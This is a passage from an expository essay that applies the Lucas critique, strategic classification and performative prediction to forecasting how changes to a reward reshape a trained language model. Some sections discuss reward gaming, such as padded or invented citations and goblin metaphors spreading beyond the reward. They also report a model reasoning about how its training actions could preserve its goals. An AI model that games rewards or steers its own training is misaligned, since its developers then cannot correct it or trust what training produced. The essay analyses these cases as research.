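The first equation describes the structure, in which people respond with strength g to the value they expect the government's choice x to take. The second describes the government's rule, under which x persists from one year to the next at rate l. People who know this rule expect l · x(t), and substituting that into the first equation gives the third. A regression on past data estimates the third equation, which is the reduced form.

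For example, let x be the amount by which an investment subsidy exceeds its normal level, and y the extra investment by firms, both in millions. Take g = 1 and l = 0.9. When the subsidy is 10 above normal, firms expect it to be 9 above normal next year, so they invest an extra 9. The regression correctly gives a coefficient of 0.9. The government then announces that future increases in the subsidy will fade quickly, with l = 0.2. When the subsidy is next 10 above normal, firms expect 2 and invest an extra 2, but the old regression still predicts 9. The true coefficient has fallen to 0.2, even though firms respond to expected subsidies as they did before (g is still 1).

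An economist who knew the first two equations could have got the right answer from the same records. The subsidy's history shows that l was 0.9. Dividing the regression coefficient by l gives g = 1, and multiplying g by the new l gives 0.2.

But the records can't confirm that the first equation is right. Suppose firms never look ahead and invest 0.9 for each unit of this year's subsidy out of habit. The old data would look the same, but after the announcement these firms would still invest an extra 9, rather than the 2 that the first equation predicts. Choosing between the two explanations requires either a theory of how firms decide or evidence from a time when they expected something different.

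### Finding relationships that survive

Lucas's remedy was to describe the government's behaviour as a rule with parameters λ, treat θ as a function θ(λ), and estimate that function. Economists could then compare the effects of different rules rather than arbitrary sequences of decisions. He added that people must understand the new rule, because if a government changes course without explanation, they find out gradually and their response is hard to forecast. He concluded that policymakers who want to predict how citizens will react "must take the latter into their confidence".

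Many economists followed this advice by building models from people's preferences and the available technology, hoping that these "deep" parameters would stay fixed. That hope was only partly justified. *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez, 2007) let the parameters of such a model vary over time and found that those describing how firms and households set prices moved with inflation. Hurtado, an economist at the Bank of Spain, concluded that a standard model of this kind would have shifted in the early 1970s much as an old Phillips curve did. Estrella and Fuhrer, of the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, found some forward-looking models less stable than simpler models that fitted the data better. These results don't justify returning to the older method, but they do mean that modellers who treat a parameter as structural need to test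 whether it stays fixed under the kind of change in question.

*What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) offers a way to depend less on such models. In the subsidy example, suppose the government had occasionally announced under the old rule that a particular increase would be brief. Firms that look ahead would then have invested an extra 2, and firms acting from habit an extra 9, so the records would show which explanation was right. They would also show directly what to expect from a rule that makes every increase brief, as long as firms care only about how long the subsidy will last and not about why.

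McKay and Wolf prove a general version of this. In a broad class of linear models, an economist can calculate what would happen under another rule from the known effects of different surprises, including announcements about the future. The surprises must be varied enough to reproduce the path people would expect under that rule. This could take a very large number of surprises, so in practice the method uses the combination of available ones that comes closest to that path. With two kinds of American interest-rate surprise, one short-lived and one more gradual, McKay and Wolf could closely approximate several alternative rules, though not a fixed interest rate.

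Their method requires all the surprises to occur at the start. An earlier approach imitated a new rule by adding a surprise in every period. The rule then held in hindsight, but nobody had expected it to, so the Lucas critique still applied.

The proof assumes that people do not treat the government's choices as clues to something that only the government knows. It also assumes that the effects are roughly linear, so the method suits a new way of responding to recessions better than a new inflation target.

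### How much the critique matters in practice

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice* (1995), Ericsson and Irons collected every article in a major citation index that cited Lucas's paper. They found almost no empirical support for the critique and many studies that contradicted it.

The Federal Reserve's way of setting interest rates appeared to have changed over the preceding decades, yet simple equations fitted to past data often looked stable. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offers an explanation. He simulated an economy of forward-looking people and changed the central bank's rule by about as much as it had changed in reality. The equations' coefficients changed, as Lucas had predicted, but generally too little for standard tests to detect. In a small theoretical model where people relied very heavily on expectations, the coefficient on past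 output varied by 0.28 across three plausible rules. The changes were much smaller in versions where people relied on expectations more moderately.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, attribute the failure to find shifts in a model's coefficients to the tests used. The usual tests assume that random errors are equally large before and after a rule change. But a new rule can alter the size of the errors as well as the coefficients, which makes a shift in the coefficients harder to detect. After allowing for this, they found that the critique mattered both in simulated data and in American data from around the early 1980s. Whichever explanation is right, a test that finds no shift is weak evidence that none occurred.

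Marcellino and Salmon also object to the theory. If people are as rational as Lucas assumed, they must know that governments sometimes change policy, so their decision rules should already allow for it and need not change when it happens. *Modest policy interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) offers one model of such people. They know that the money supply can grow under either of two regimes, and they infer from recent growth which one is probably in force. Their method of deciding never changes, but when their beliefs about the regime shift, a simple relationship estimated under one regime no longer holds. The critique therefore still applies despite the objection, but only when events give people a reason to change their beliefs.

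Leeper and Zha proposed a test of when it is safe to ignore the critique. They call an intervention modest if its direct effects stay within the normal range under the existing regime, which they put at roughly two standard deviations. People would then have little reason to suspect that the regime had changed. Many of the actions that the Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest by this test. A small change that lasts a long time is more likely to make the forecast wrong than a large but brief one.

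In *Practical Policy Evaluation*, Kocherlakota (2018) goes further, arguing that policymakers rarely choose between whole regimes. They usually face one more decision of a familiar kind, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point. A regression on past decisions can guide them if two conditions hold. Each option must be one that people consider possible under the existing strategy, so that choosing it doesn't change their view of that strategy. Some of the variation in past decisions must also have come from causes that affected the economy only through the decisions themselves. The random multipliers that Bing applied to its reserves provided such variation.

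### What is structural about a reward change

When a team changes a reward function, the reward corresponds to the government's rule, and the trained model corresponds to people's decision rules. (Economists call the government's rule a policy, but here "policy" means the trained model.) Any correlation between score and quality in the log is a reduced-form relationship, because it depends on the mixture of responses that the old reward produced.

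In the feverish-child example, the correlation between the new rubric score and the reviewer's mark was 0.92 in the log. After training with β = 1, it is 0.15. After training with β = 0.25, it is almost exactly −1, because nearly every response is now either a very good answer or a page-long list that scores one point higher. True value rose with β = 1 and fell with β = 0.25, so the loss of the correlation doesn't show whether training has done harm, only that the backtest figure no longer describes the model.

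In the example, the reviewer's mark for each kind of answer, the starting shares and the formula for the ideal policy were the same before and after training. In general, the nearest equivalents of economic structure are the starting model, the training algorithm and the set of behaviours that training can reach. The preview made by reweighting the log uses all three, but it can include only the reachable behaviours that the log contains. The preview is a small structural forecast of the kind Lucas recommended, while re-scoring the log measures only a reduced form.

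The structure of a real training run is less dependable. The reviewer's marks, for instance, can change as the economists' pricing parameters did. In the table, an answer with the right next step and two relevant warning signs earns ten out of ten, but that is an average over answers the old model wrote. The new model might give the same kind of answer but choose relevant signs that are easy to name over those that matter most for the child, and the average mark for that kind would then fall. Dividing the log into narrower kinds of answer would help, until each kind contained too few to give a reliable average.

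Adding one point to a rubric may not be a modest intervention under Leeper and Zha's test. The new criterion may make little difference to any single response, but it influences every update in the training run, so it resembles the small, persistent intervention that they found more dangerous. The preference for goblins in OpenAI's Nerdy reward was an intervention of this kind. A better measure of modesty would be how far the trained policy is likely to move compared with previous runs.

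Earlier reward changes could serve as the counterpart of McKay and Wolf's surprises if the team kept records of what each one did. The formula for the ideal policy suggests how to combine them. For any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

log(p₁(y) / p₁(y′)) = log(p₀(y) / p₀(y′)) + (r₁(y) − r₁(y′)) / β

where p₀ is the reference policy. The effects of separate additions to the reward therefore add up on the log scale. If one addition tripled the odds of a concise answer over a long one, and another doubled them, making both additions together should multiply the odds by six. This holds only for the same starting model and the same β, and real runs will depart from it. A team with records of several runs could check by how much. Learned simulators of training rely on past runs in a similar way.

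### Foresight and selection

The two settings differ most in how agents come to change their behaviour. The people in Lucas's argument understand the new rule and work out how to respond, whereas reinforcement learning mostly makes behaviour more common because it happened to score well.

Lucas observed that an explicitly temporary income tax would change households' spending patterns immediately. But a model in training usually responds to a new reward only once the updates begin, and then gradually, so the team can measure its behaviour along the way and stop the run if something goes wrong.

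Foresight also lets people do things they have never tried. An applicant who learns that essays count for more can hire a tutor the same day, even if no previous applicant has done so. Training can only reinforce responses the model produces, so a trick that appears once in a million responses cannot affect training until the model happens to produce it. A log of past behaviour therefore predicts the effects of selection better than the effects of foresight.

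However, selection can also produce behaviour that someone who understood the reward would not choose. The goblin metaphors spread to responses where the Nerdy reward had never applied and where they earned no reward. An economist who assumed that the model would maximise its reward would not have predicted this.

The team has one advantage over economists, who have to guess what people believe about a rule. Lucas thought people's responses would be unpredictable unless they and the economist understood the rule in the same way. The team knows both the reward and the training algorithm, and when training works purely by selection, the model's beliefs about the reward don't matter. The team still has to predict how applicants, human graders and users will respond, and they do look ahead. Research on strategic classification offers a way to model such people by assigning a cost to each change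 in behaviour.

Recent evidence suggests that models can look ahead too. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, published by the safety organisation Apollo Research in October 2026, reports that the language model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

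Reasoning of this kind is still occasional, so selection remains the better first approximation. But where it influences what a model does in training, the model's beliefs matter as firms' expectations did in the subsidy example. Two models could respond differently to the same reward because they had different beliefs about its purpose or about what training would do to them. We could not detect that difference in beliefs from the reward function or the logged scores.

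## Strategic classification and the cost of gaming a score

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school began choosing pupils by the number of books their parents own, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a model of how people respond to a rule. Lucas had explained why behaviour changes when rules change. In this model, a designer can calculate how much it will change by comparing what a better score is worth to each person with what it costs to get.

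The model is a game with two moves:

1. The designer publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects each applicant on the basis of features x, such as the number of books at home.
2. Each applicant sees the rule and may change x to x′. The change costs the applicant c(x, x′), the manipulation cost. The applicant's best response is the x′ that maximises f(x′) − c(x, x′).

The designer can work out every applicant's best response in advance, and so chooses the rule that will classify the most applicants correctly after they have all responded. Correctness is judged on the applicant's original features, so the model counts every change as gaming. Hardt and his co-authors count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected applicant gains 2 by getting in and will make a change only if it costs less than 2.

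*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a simple example of such a rule. Suppose applicants with a score of 50 or more are qualified, and anyone can add up to two points. If the bar is at 50, unqualified applicants with 48 or 49 will get in. The designer can restore perfect accuracy by raising the bar to 52, which an applicant with 50 can reach and an applicant with 49 can't. But qualified applicants with 50 or 51 then have to add points to get in. The paper calls this burden the "cost of strategy".

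With many features, the best rule can be much harder to find. Hardt and his co-authors prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get close to it for every manipulation cost function. But they give an efficient algorithm for cases like the books, where the price of each state doesn't depend on how the applicant reached it. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the cost function was only roughly right.

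### Two more citations

Most rewards are graded rather than accept-or-reject. Suppose a company pays freelance writers for reference articles according to a rubric. In the log, each extra citation is associated with 0.5 more points of quality. A new rubric awards one point per citation, and adding d citations takes a writer 0.25·d² of effort, measured in the same points.

A writer who adds d citations has a net gain of d − 0.25·d². This is largest where its slope, 1 − 0.5·d, equals zero, so the best response is to add two citations. The writer then earns 2 points for 1 point of effort. A third citation would add one more point but take another 1.25 points of effort.

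| | Change in citations | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast from re-scoring | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast from best response and the logged regression | +2 | +1.0 |
| Outcome if the added citations are as useful as the old ones | +2 | +1.0 |
| Outcome if the added citations are hollow | +2 | 0 |

Re-scoring assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. If the added citations don't improve the articles, re-scoring gets quality right by luck, but it misses the two extra points that the company now pays each writer for the same work. The second forecast predicts the writers' behaviour correctly but may still get quality wrong, because 0.5 is a reduced-form number that describes articles whose writers cited sources for reasons other than pay.

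### Gaming and improvement

The cost function determines how many citations writers add, but the effect on quality depends on what citations do to an article. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this difference to define gaming. Let Y be true quality. The improvement that a rule produces is

improvement = average Y after agents respond to the rule − average Y before

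If this is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

Their example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants who learn this will contribute more, which will make them more skilled if contributing teaches people to program, but not if skilled programmers merely tend to contribute more. The company's records may fit both explanations equally well, because skill and contributions rise together in either case.

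A better algorithm can't get around this. Miller and his co-authors prove that any procedure that reliably finds improving rules must also solve a causal inference problem. Suppose a program takes any set of manipulation costs and either returns an improving rule or reports that none exists. The company could enter costs that make it practical for applicants to change only their open-source contributions. If the program returned a rule, contributions must affect skill. By repeating this with other features, the company could find out what causes what. Correlations alone can't supply that information, so the program would need another source of causal knowledge. The proof holds even if applicants' responses are only approximately optimal.

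Rewarding a feature can improve quality even if the feature itself doesn't cause quality, so checking for that causal link isn't enough. Suppose practice raises skill, skill raises a test score, and the rule rewards only the score. Raising the score does nothing for skill, but if practice makes a higher score easier to get, applicants will practise. Rewarding citations could work the same way. Even if readers never look at them, a writer who finds citations easier to add after reading the sources may read more and write a better article.

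One way to get causal knowledge is to vary the rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes earlier work that used published rules as instruments, meaning sources of variation that affect an outcome only through the behaviour they change. The company could pay a random half of its writers per citation and have experts mark everyone's articles. If the paid half added two citations each and earned marks one point higher, the added citations would be as useful as the old ones. If both halves earned the same marks, the added citations would not have improved the articles. The experiment would also reveal the manipulation cost, which affects how many citations writers add for a given payment.

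### When some people can game more cheaply than others

Hollow citations do damage when some writers add more of them than others. If every writer added two, the company could subtract two from each count and recover the honest counts. Suppose instead that half the writers have software that inserts references, which lowers their cost to 0.05·d². At one point per citation, they add ten while the others add two. A thin article with three honest citations then has 13 if its writer uses the software, while a well-researched article with eight has 10 if its writer doesn't.

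A smaller payment reduces this distortion. Suppose the company wants the score to estimate quality and pays writers the score itself, with w points per citation. The two groups then add 2w and 10w hollow citations, which raise their scores by 2w² and 10w². If honest citations have a variance of 4 and are unrelated to a writer's costs, the avoidable part of the mean squared error is

4·(0.5 − w)² + 16·w⁴

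The first term is the error from giving honest citations the wrong weight, and the second comes from the differences in gaming. On logged articles only the first term matters, so a backtest would choose w = 0.5. Once writers respond, that choice gives an error of 1.0. The best w is about 0.29, and its error is also about 0.29.

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested this idea in a field experiment in Kenya. They gave 1,557 people an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their smartphone use. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to decide how much to lend. Some borrowers have learned to game those decisions, and one fraudster took $30,000 from a lender in a day after studying its approvals with 30 SIM cards.

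The first stage measured manipulation costs. In control weeks, participants' pay did not depend on how they used their phones. In other weeks, the app offered each participant a randomly chosen rate for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Some rates were negative, so participants lost money for each call or text.

Björkegren and his co-authors assumed that changing a behaviour by d costs ½·c·d², so someone paid w per unit adds w/c units. (In the citation example c is 0.5, which gives two citations.) With money in US cents, they estimated c at 0.035 for outgoing texts, so paying one cent per text would produce about 29 more texts a week. For outgoing calls c was 0.48, so the same payment would produce only about two more calls. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as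 those at the 10th.

The researchers then trained two rules for each of several personal characteristics, including income and performance on an intelligence test. They fitted the standard rule with LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops less useful features, and assumed that behaviour would stay as it was in the control weeks. They chose the strategy-robust rule to minimise the expected error after participants had responded to it. Both rules used at most three features. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.4 cents per outgoing text, while the strategy-robust rule deducted 0.1 cents. The strategy-robust rule also used evening texts instead of incoming texts, which are easier to manipulate.

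In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for example, having a high income. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what different behaviour would earn. The table gives the typical error in the payments (root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
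|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, with no incentive to game | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Forecast for a visible formula | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| Result with a hidden formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Result with a visible formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

A backtest on the control weeks would have favoured the standard rule, but when participants could see the formula, the strategy-robust rule's error was 11% smaller (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

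The forecasts ranked the rules correctly but exaggerated the damage to the standard one. They implied that its error would rise by $4.12 from the control weeks, but it rose by $0.98. They also depended on allowing for unexplained differences in gaming ability, and the researchers had to decide partly by judgement how much weight to give these differences. Without them, the model predicted the errors of visible rules no better than assuming that nobody would respond.

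If a team already has a reward in force, its log includes responses to that reward. The 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* shows how to jointly estimate people's natural behaviour and their cost of changing it in this case. The method still needs random variation in the payment for each behaviour, which an ordinary log rarely contains.

Surveys are a less expensive way to estimate these costs. Björkegren and his co-authors asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the incentives. The costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with those from the experiment. In simulations, rules based on these answers still did much better than the standard rule for one of two characteristics and about as well for the other.

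### Unknown costs, mistaken beliefs and hidden rules

Podimata's 2025 review of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, finds that most models assume that the designer knows the manipulation costs and that agents see the rule and respond to it optimally. Each assumption can fail in practice.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, argue that much of the difficulty in real policy comes from not knowing how people will respond. They prove that if the assumed costs are even slightly wrong, there is some population for which a rule that looks perfect will do no better than chance. They suggest listing all the plausible costs and choosing the rule with the best worst-case result across them. Their proof uses a population constructed to make the error as harmful as possible. The Kenyan survey suggests that rough cost estimates can still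 be useful in more ordinary cases.

More logged data may not reveal how hard it is for agents to change their features. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that a designer can't find out how earlier agents would have responded to a different rule. They show that a designer can still learn a good rule if the true set of possible changes is one of a known list of candidates. In the simplest case, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. But the designer must see people's features both before and after they respond.

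People also misjudge rules they can see. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports a user study in which participants tended to underestimate the weight of the most important feature and overestimate that of the least important one. The bias grew when the rule had more features or more uneven weights. In the citation example, a writer who believed citations earned half a point each would add one instead of two.

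Ebrahimi and his co-authors show that clumsy gaming can be worse for the designer than skilful gaming. Some qualified people put their effort into the wrong features and fall just short of the bar, while some unqualified people overshoot and get in. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) compares the standard model with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. The prospect theory model predicted people's changes more accurately on data from experiments about hiring and medical treatment.

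Designers often try to prevent gaming by keeping the rule secret, and in Kenya this worked. Showing participants the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. Switching to the strategy-robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%. Participants mostly guessed wrong when they could not see the formula, with only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they could see it.

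However, the Kenyan participants had little chance to learn. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later faced a hidden rule for that characteristic. Hardt and his co-authors warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models agents who estimate the rule from such examples.

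Hiding a rule can even lead the designer to make more mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers applicants who can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as when universities publish last year's cutoffs. The applicants respond to an average of past rules in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In the worst case, the designer can make about 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as with a visible rule, or ten times as many if γ is 0.9. One reason is that applicants with a wrong idea of the rule may change their features even when no change would get them accepted, which makes it harder to infer their original features. A company that often revises its grading guidelines could have this problem with human graders who remember the old versions.

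Language models can help preview how people might respond to a scoring rule. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 how each person should divide their effort between features, without showing the models the rule. On average, the advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response did. In two settings GPT-5's advice raised them more, which was possible because the theoretical agents used a simplified version of the rule. The advice to individuals varied more than the theoretical responses and spread effort more evenly across features.

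Xie and his co-authors compared the models with theory and left the comparison with people for later work. Participants in the user study departed from that theory, so a language model that agrees with it isn't necessarily a good stand-in for a person. The simulation is more informative about people who ask a language model for advice and follow it. It also suggests that keeping the rule secret will offer less protection as more people do so, because the models gave effective advice without seeing it.

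### When the agent is a model in training

RLHF trains a policy to maximize reward minus a KL penalty. This has the same form as the agent's objective in strategic classification, score minus manipulation cost, so the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective is a best response to the reward.

Suppose the number of citations in the reference model's answers to a prompt is roughly normally distributed with a variance of 2. Raising the average by d without changing the spread then incurs a penalty of β·d²/4. With β = 1, this equals the writers' cost of 0.25·d² in the citation example, and a reward of one point per citation leads the model to add two citations. With β = 0.25, it adds eight.

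The assumption of known costs therefore suits a model better than people, because the team sets β itself. But this cost measures only how unusual a response is for the reference model. An invented citation incurs no larger a penalty than a real one if the reference model is equally likely to write it. Without a KL penalty, there is no explicit cost, and how much the model changes depends on details such as the learning rate and the length of the run.

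The effect on quality can also differ. Hardt's model treats each applicant's true quality as fixed, but a response has no quality until the language model writes it. In the ideal solution, the change in a response's probability depends only on its reward, so answers with five citations become more common, but the mix of answers within that group stays the same as in the log. If each citation is associated with 0.5 more quality among answers to the same prompt, the regression's forecast of +1.0 is correct. Human writers who pad their articles would produce no gain in quality under the same reward.

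Real training can end up closer to the writers' result. A model may learn a general habit of adding citations, even to answers where it has nothing to cite. OpenAI's models similarly mentioned goblins in responses where doing so earned no reward. The forecast also becomes unreliable when the penalty is weak. With β = 0.25, the average moves by more than five standard deviations, and the log would contain almost no answers with that many citations to use for judging their quality.

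The assumption of full rationality fails differently for training than for people, who can misread a rubric's weights. Training avoids that error because it uses the scores themselves, but it may stop well short of the best response or never find it.

Hiding the rule does little to stop a model from gaming it during training. A team can keep the rubric out of the model's prompts, but every score used in an update carries information about what the rubric rewards. An applicant might learn the outcome of one application a year, whereas a training run scores many responses to the same prompt and reinforces whatever distinguishes the high-scoring responses from the rest.

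## Performative prediction and the size of a backtest's error

Strategic classification predicts behaviour from what each person would gain and lose by changing it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the population's response without modelling the reasons for it. It uses a function called the distribution map, which takes a deployed model and returns the data that will arise once the model is in use. The map covers strategic gaming and any other way a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Predictions with such effects are called performative. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate and so make default more likely. A team that knows roughly how strongly the data respond to the model can put an upper limit on a backtest's error, even if it doesn't know why they respond.

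### The loss that a backtest measures

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, z for one record (such as a borrower's details and whether the loan was repaid) and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on that record. The distribution map D gives D(θ), the distribution of records after the model with parameters θ goes into use. Perdomo and his co-authors define two averages:

performative risk: PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over records from D(θ)

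decoupled risk: DPR(θ₀, θ₁) = average of ℓ(z; θ₁) over records from D(θ₀)

The performative risk is the loss that a model will have in use. In the decoupled risk, one model produces the data and a different one makes the predictions. A backtest measures the decoupled risk, with the old model as θ₀ and the new one as θ₁. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, split the new model's loss accordingly:

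PR(θ₁) = DPR(θ₀, θ₁) + [PR(θ₁) − DPR(θ₀, θ₁)]

The first term is the backtest and the bracket is its error, so a team can reduce the loss in two ways. It can fit existing data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or push the data towards a distribution that is easier to predict, which they call steering. A backtest measures the improvement from learning but not from steering.

Perdomo and his co-authors illustrate this with a biased coin. Suppose there are two coins, marked X = +1 and X = −1. The model forecasts that a coin will land heads with probability 1/2 + θX. The true probability is

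1/2 + μX + εθX

where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the effect of the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. A short calculation gives

DPR(θ₀, θ₁) = 1/4 − 2(μ + εθ₀)θ₁ + θ₁²

Suppose μ = 0.2 and the old model has θ = 0, so it forecasts 50% for both coins. In the log, the +1 coin lands heads 70% of the time and the −1 coin 30%. The old model's loss is 0.25. The model that fits the log best has θ = 0.2. It forecasts exactly those percentages, and its loss in the backtest is 0.21. The table shows what happens when that model goes into use.

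| | ε = 0.2 (self-fulfilling) | ε = −0.2 (self-defeating) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of heads for the +1 coin | 70% | 70% |
| True chance once the forecast is in use | 74% | 66% |
| Loss predicted by the backtest | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Realised loss | 0.194 | 0.226 |

A video site's recommendations can be self-fulfilling, because people watch what the site displays prominently. Traffic forecasts can be self-defeating, because drivers crowd onto the road with the shortest predicted journey. The two coins produce identical logs under the old model, because a forecast with θ = 0 affects neither. More data from that period would not show whether the backtest was too pessimistic or too optimistic.

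### A limit on the error

The limit depends on how much the loss can change when a record changes, and on how much the records change when the model does.

The loss is L-Lipschitz in the data if moving a record by a distance d changes the model's loss on it by at most L·d. To compare whole distributions, Perdomo and his co-authors use the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the smallest average distance that the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. They call the distribution map ε-sensitive if

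distance between D(θ₀) and D(θ₁) ≤ ε · ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖

where ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ is the distance between the old and new parameters.

Now match the old records to the new ones in the way that moves the earth least. Within each pair, the new model's loss differs by at most L times the distance between the two records. Averaging over all the pairs gives a difference of at most L times the earth mover's distance, and so

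|PR(θ₁) − DPR(θ₀, θ₁)| ≤ L · ε · ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖

In the coin example, changing one outcome from tails to heads changes the loss of the model with θ = 0.2 by 0.4, so L is 0.4. The effect has a strength of 0.2 in either direction, and the parameters are 0.2 apart. The limit is therefore 0.4 · 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.016, which equals the error in both columns of the table. In most problems the error would be smaller than the limit, because the data would not all move in the direction that affects the loss most.

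The inequality implies that if the backtest predicts an improvement larger than L·ε·‖θ₁ − θ₀‖, the new model will beat the old one however the data change in response. The coin's predicted improvement is 0.04, well above the bound of 0.016, so the change is worth making even if the forecast is self-defeating.

It also explains why small changes are safer to backtest. If the team had moved only halfway, to θ = 0.1, the predicted improvement would have been 0.03, three quarters of that for the full change, and the error would have been 0.004, a quarter of that for the full change. Smaller changes don't always compare this well, because the predicted improvement also shrinks with the size of the change.

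A team needs all three numbers to use the limit. It can calculate L from the loss function and can measure the distance between the two models directly. The sensitivity ε is harder to estimate because a log collected under a single model contains no information about it. Deploying a second model shows how far the data moved between the two, which gives a lower bound on ε, but another change of the same size could move the data further.

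Once the team has a value for ε, records from several past models help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that calculates the limit from each past model and keeps the tightest one. The method can rule out some bad candidates without deploying them.

The distance between parameters can also be misleading. Two neural networks with very different parameters may make the same predictions, and people who see only the predictions will respond to both the same way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore discuss a version of sensitivity based on the distance between predictions instead.

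### Where repeated retraining settles

The usual remedy for changing data is to retrain the model on the new data, deploy it and repeat. With the self-fulfilling coin, the sequence is

0, 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496, …

which approaches 0.25. At that value the forecast for the +1 coin is 75%, and so is the true chance. Perdomo and his co-authors call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data that it produces itself. Retraining it would change nothing.

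The idea of performative prediction is older than machine learning. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts must invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that at least one forecast will come true after publication, as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this with a graph of outcomes against forecasts, both between 0 and 1. An unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast.

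A stable model is not necessarily the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest performative risk. For the self-fulfilling coin, the optimum is θ = 0.333.

| θ | Forecast for the +1 coin | True chance | Realised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (best fit to the first log) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal forecast is too confident because exaggerating makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. Up to θ = 0.333, this benefit outweighs the error that exaggerating adds. For the self-defeating coin, the optimum (0.143) is below the stable value (0.167) because a forecaster does better by understating the coin's bias.

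Backtests are least reliable as a guide near a stable point. Suppose the team has reached θ = 0.25 and considers 0.26. On the current data the loss would rise by 0.0001, so a team relying on the backtest would reject the change. In use, the loss would fall by about 0.0009. The backtest's error of about 0.001 is within the limit, but it is ten times the predicted change, and the prediction has the wrong sign. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, makes the general point that a team can confirm that a model is stable from that model's own data, but to confirm that it is optimal, the team would have to know what data every other model would produce.

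Perdomo and his co-authors prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the distribution map's sensitivity, ε, is less than γ/b. γ is the loss's minimum curvature, the slowest rate at which its slope rises as the parameters move away from their best values. b is the most that this slope can change per unit change in the data. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εb/γ. For the coin, γ and b are both 2, so retraining converges whenever ε is below 1, and with ε = 0.2 each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance.

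"Performative Prediction" also proves that a stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of the optimum. For the coin, this bound is 0.133, using the value of L at the optimum, and the actual gap is 0.083. The guarantee is weak when the forecast strongly affects the outcome. For a coin with μ = 0.05 and ε = 0.7, and θ limited to between 0 and 0.5, retraining converges to θ = 0.167, with a loss of 0.22. The optimum is θ = 0.5, which forecasts heads with certainty for the +1 coin. This forecast makes heads 90% likely, and the loss is only 0.10.

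Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 if θ is below one half and 0 otherwise. When the outcome is 1, the best fit is θ = 1, which changes the outcome to 0. The best fit is then θ = 0, which changes the outcome back to 1, so retraining alternates between θ = 1 and θ = 0 forever.

Retraining can settle even when the conditions that guarantee it are not met. Perdomo and his co-authors simulated a bank scoring 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten recorded features. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. A version that took one small step per round also settled when responses were weak, although none of the sensitivities tested met the condition that guarantees this version will settle.

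Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can succeed even when the model's influence is very strong. He assumes that the average outcome has the form

s(x) + k · f(x)

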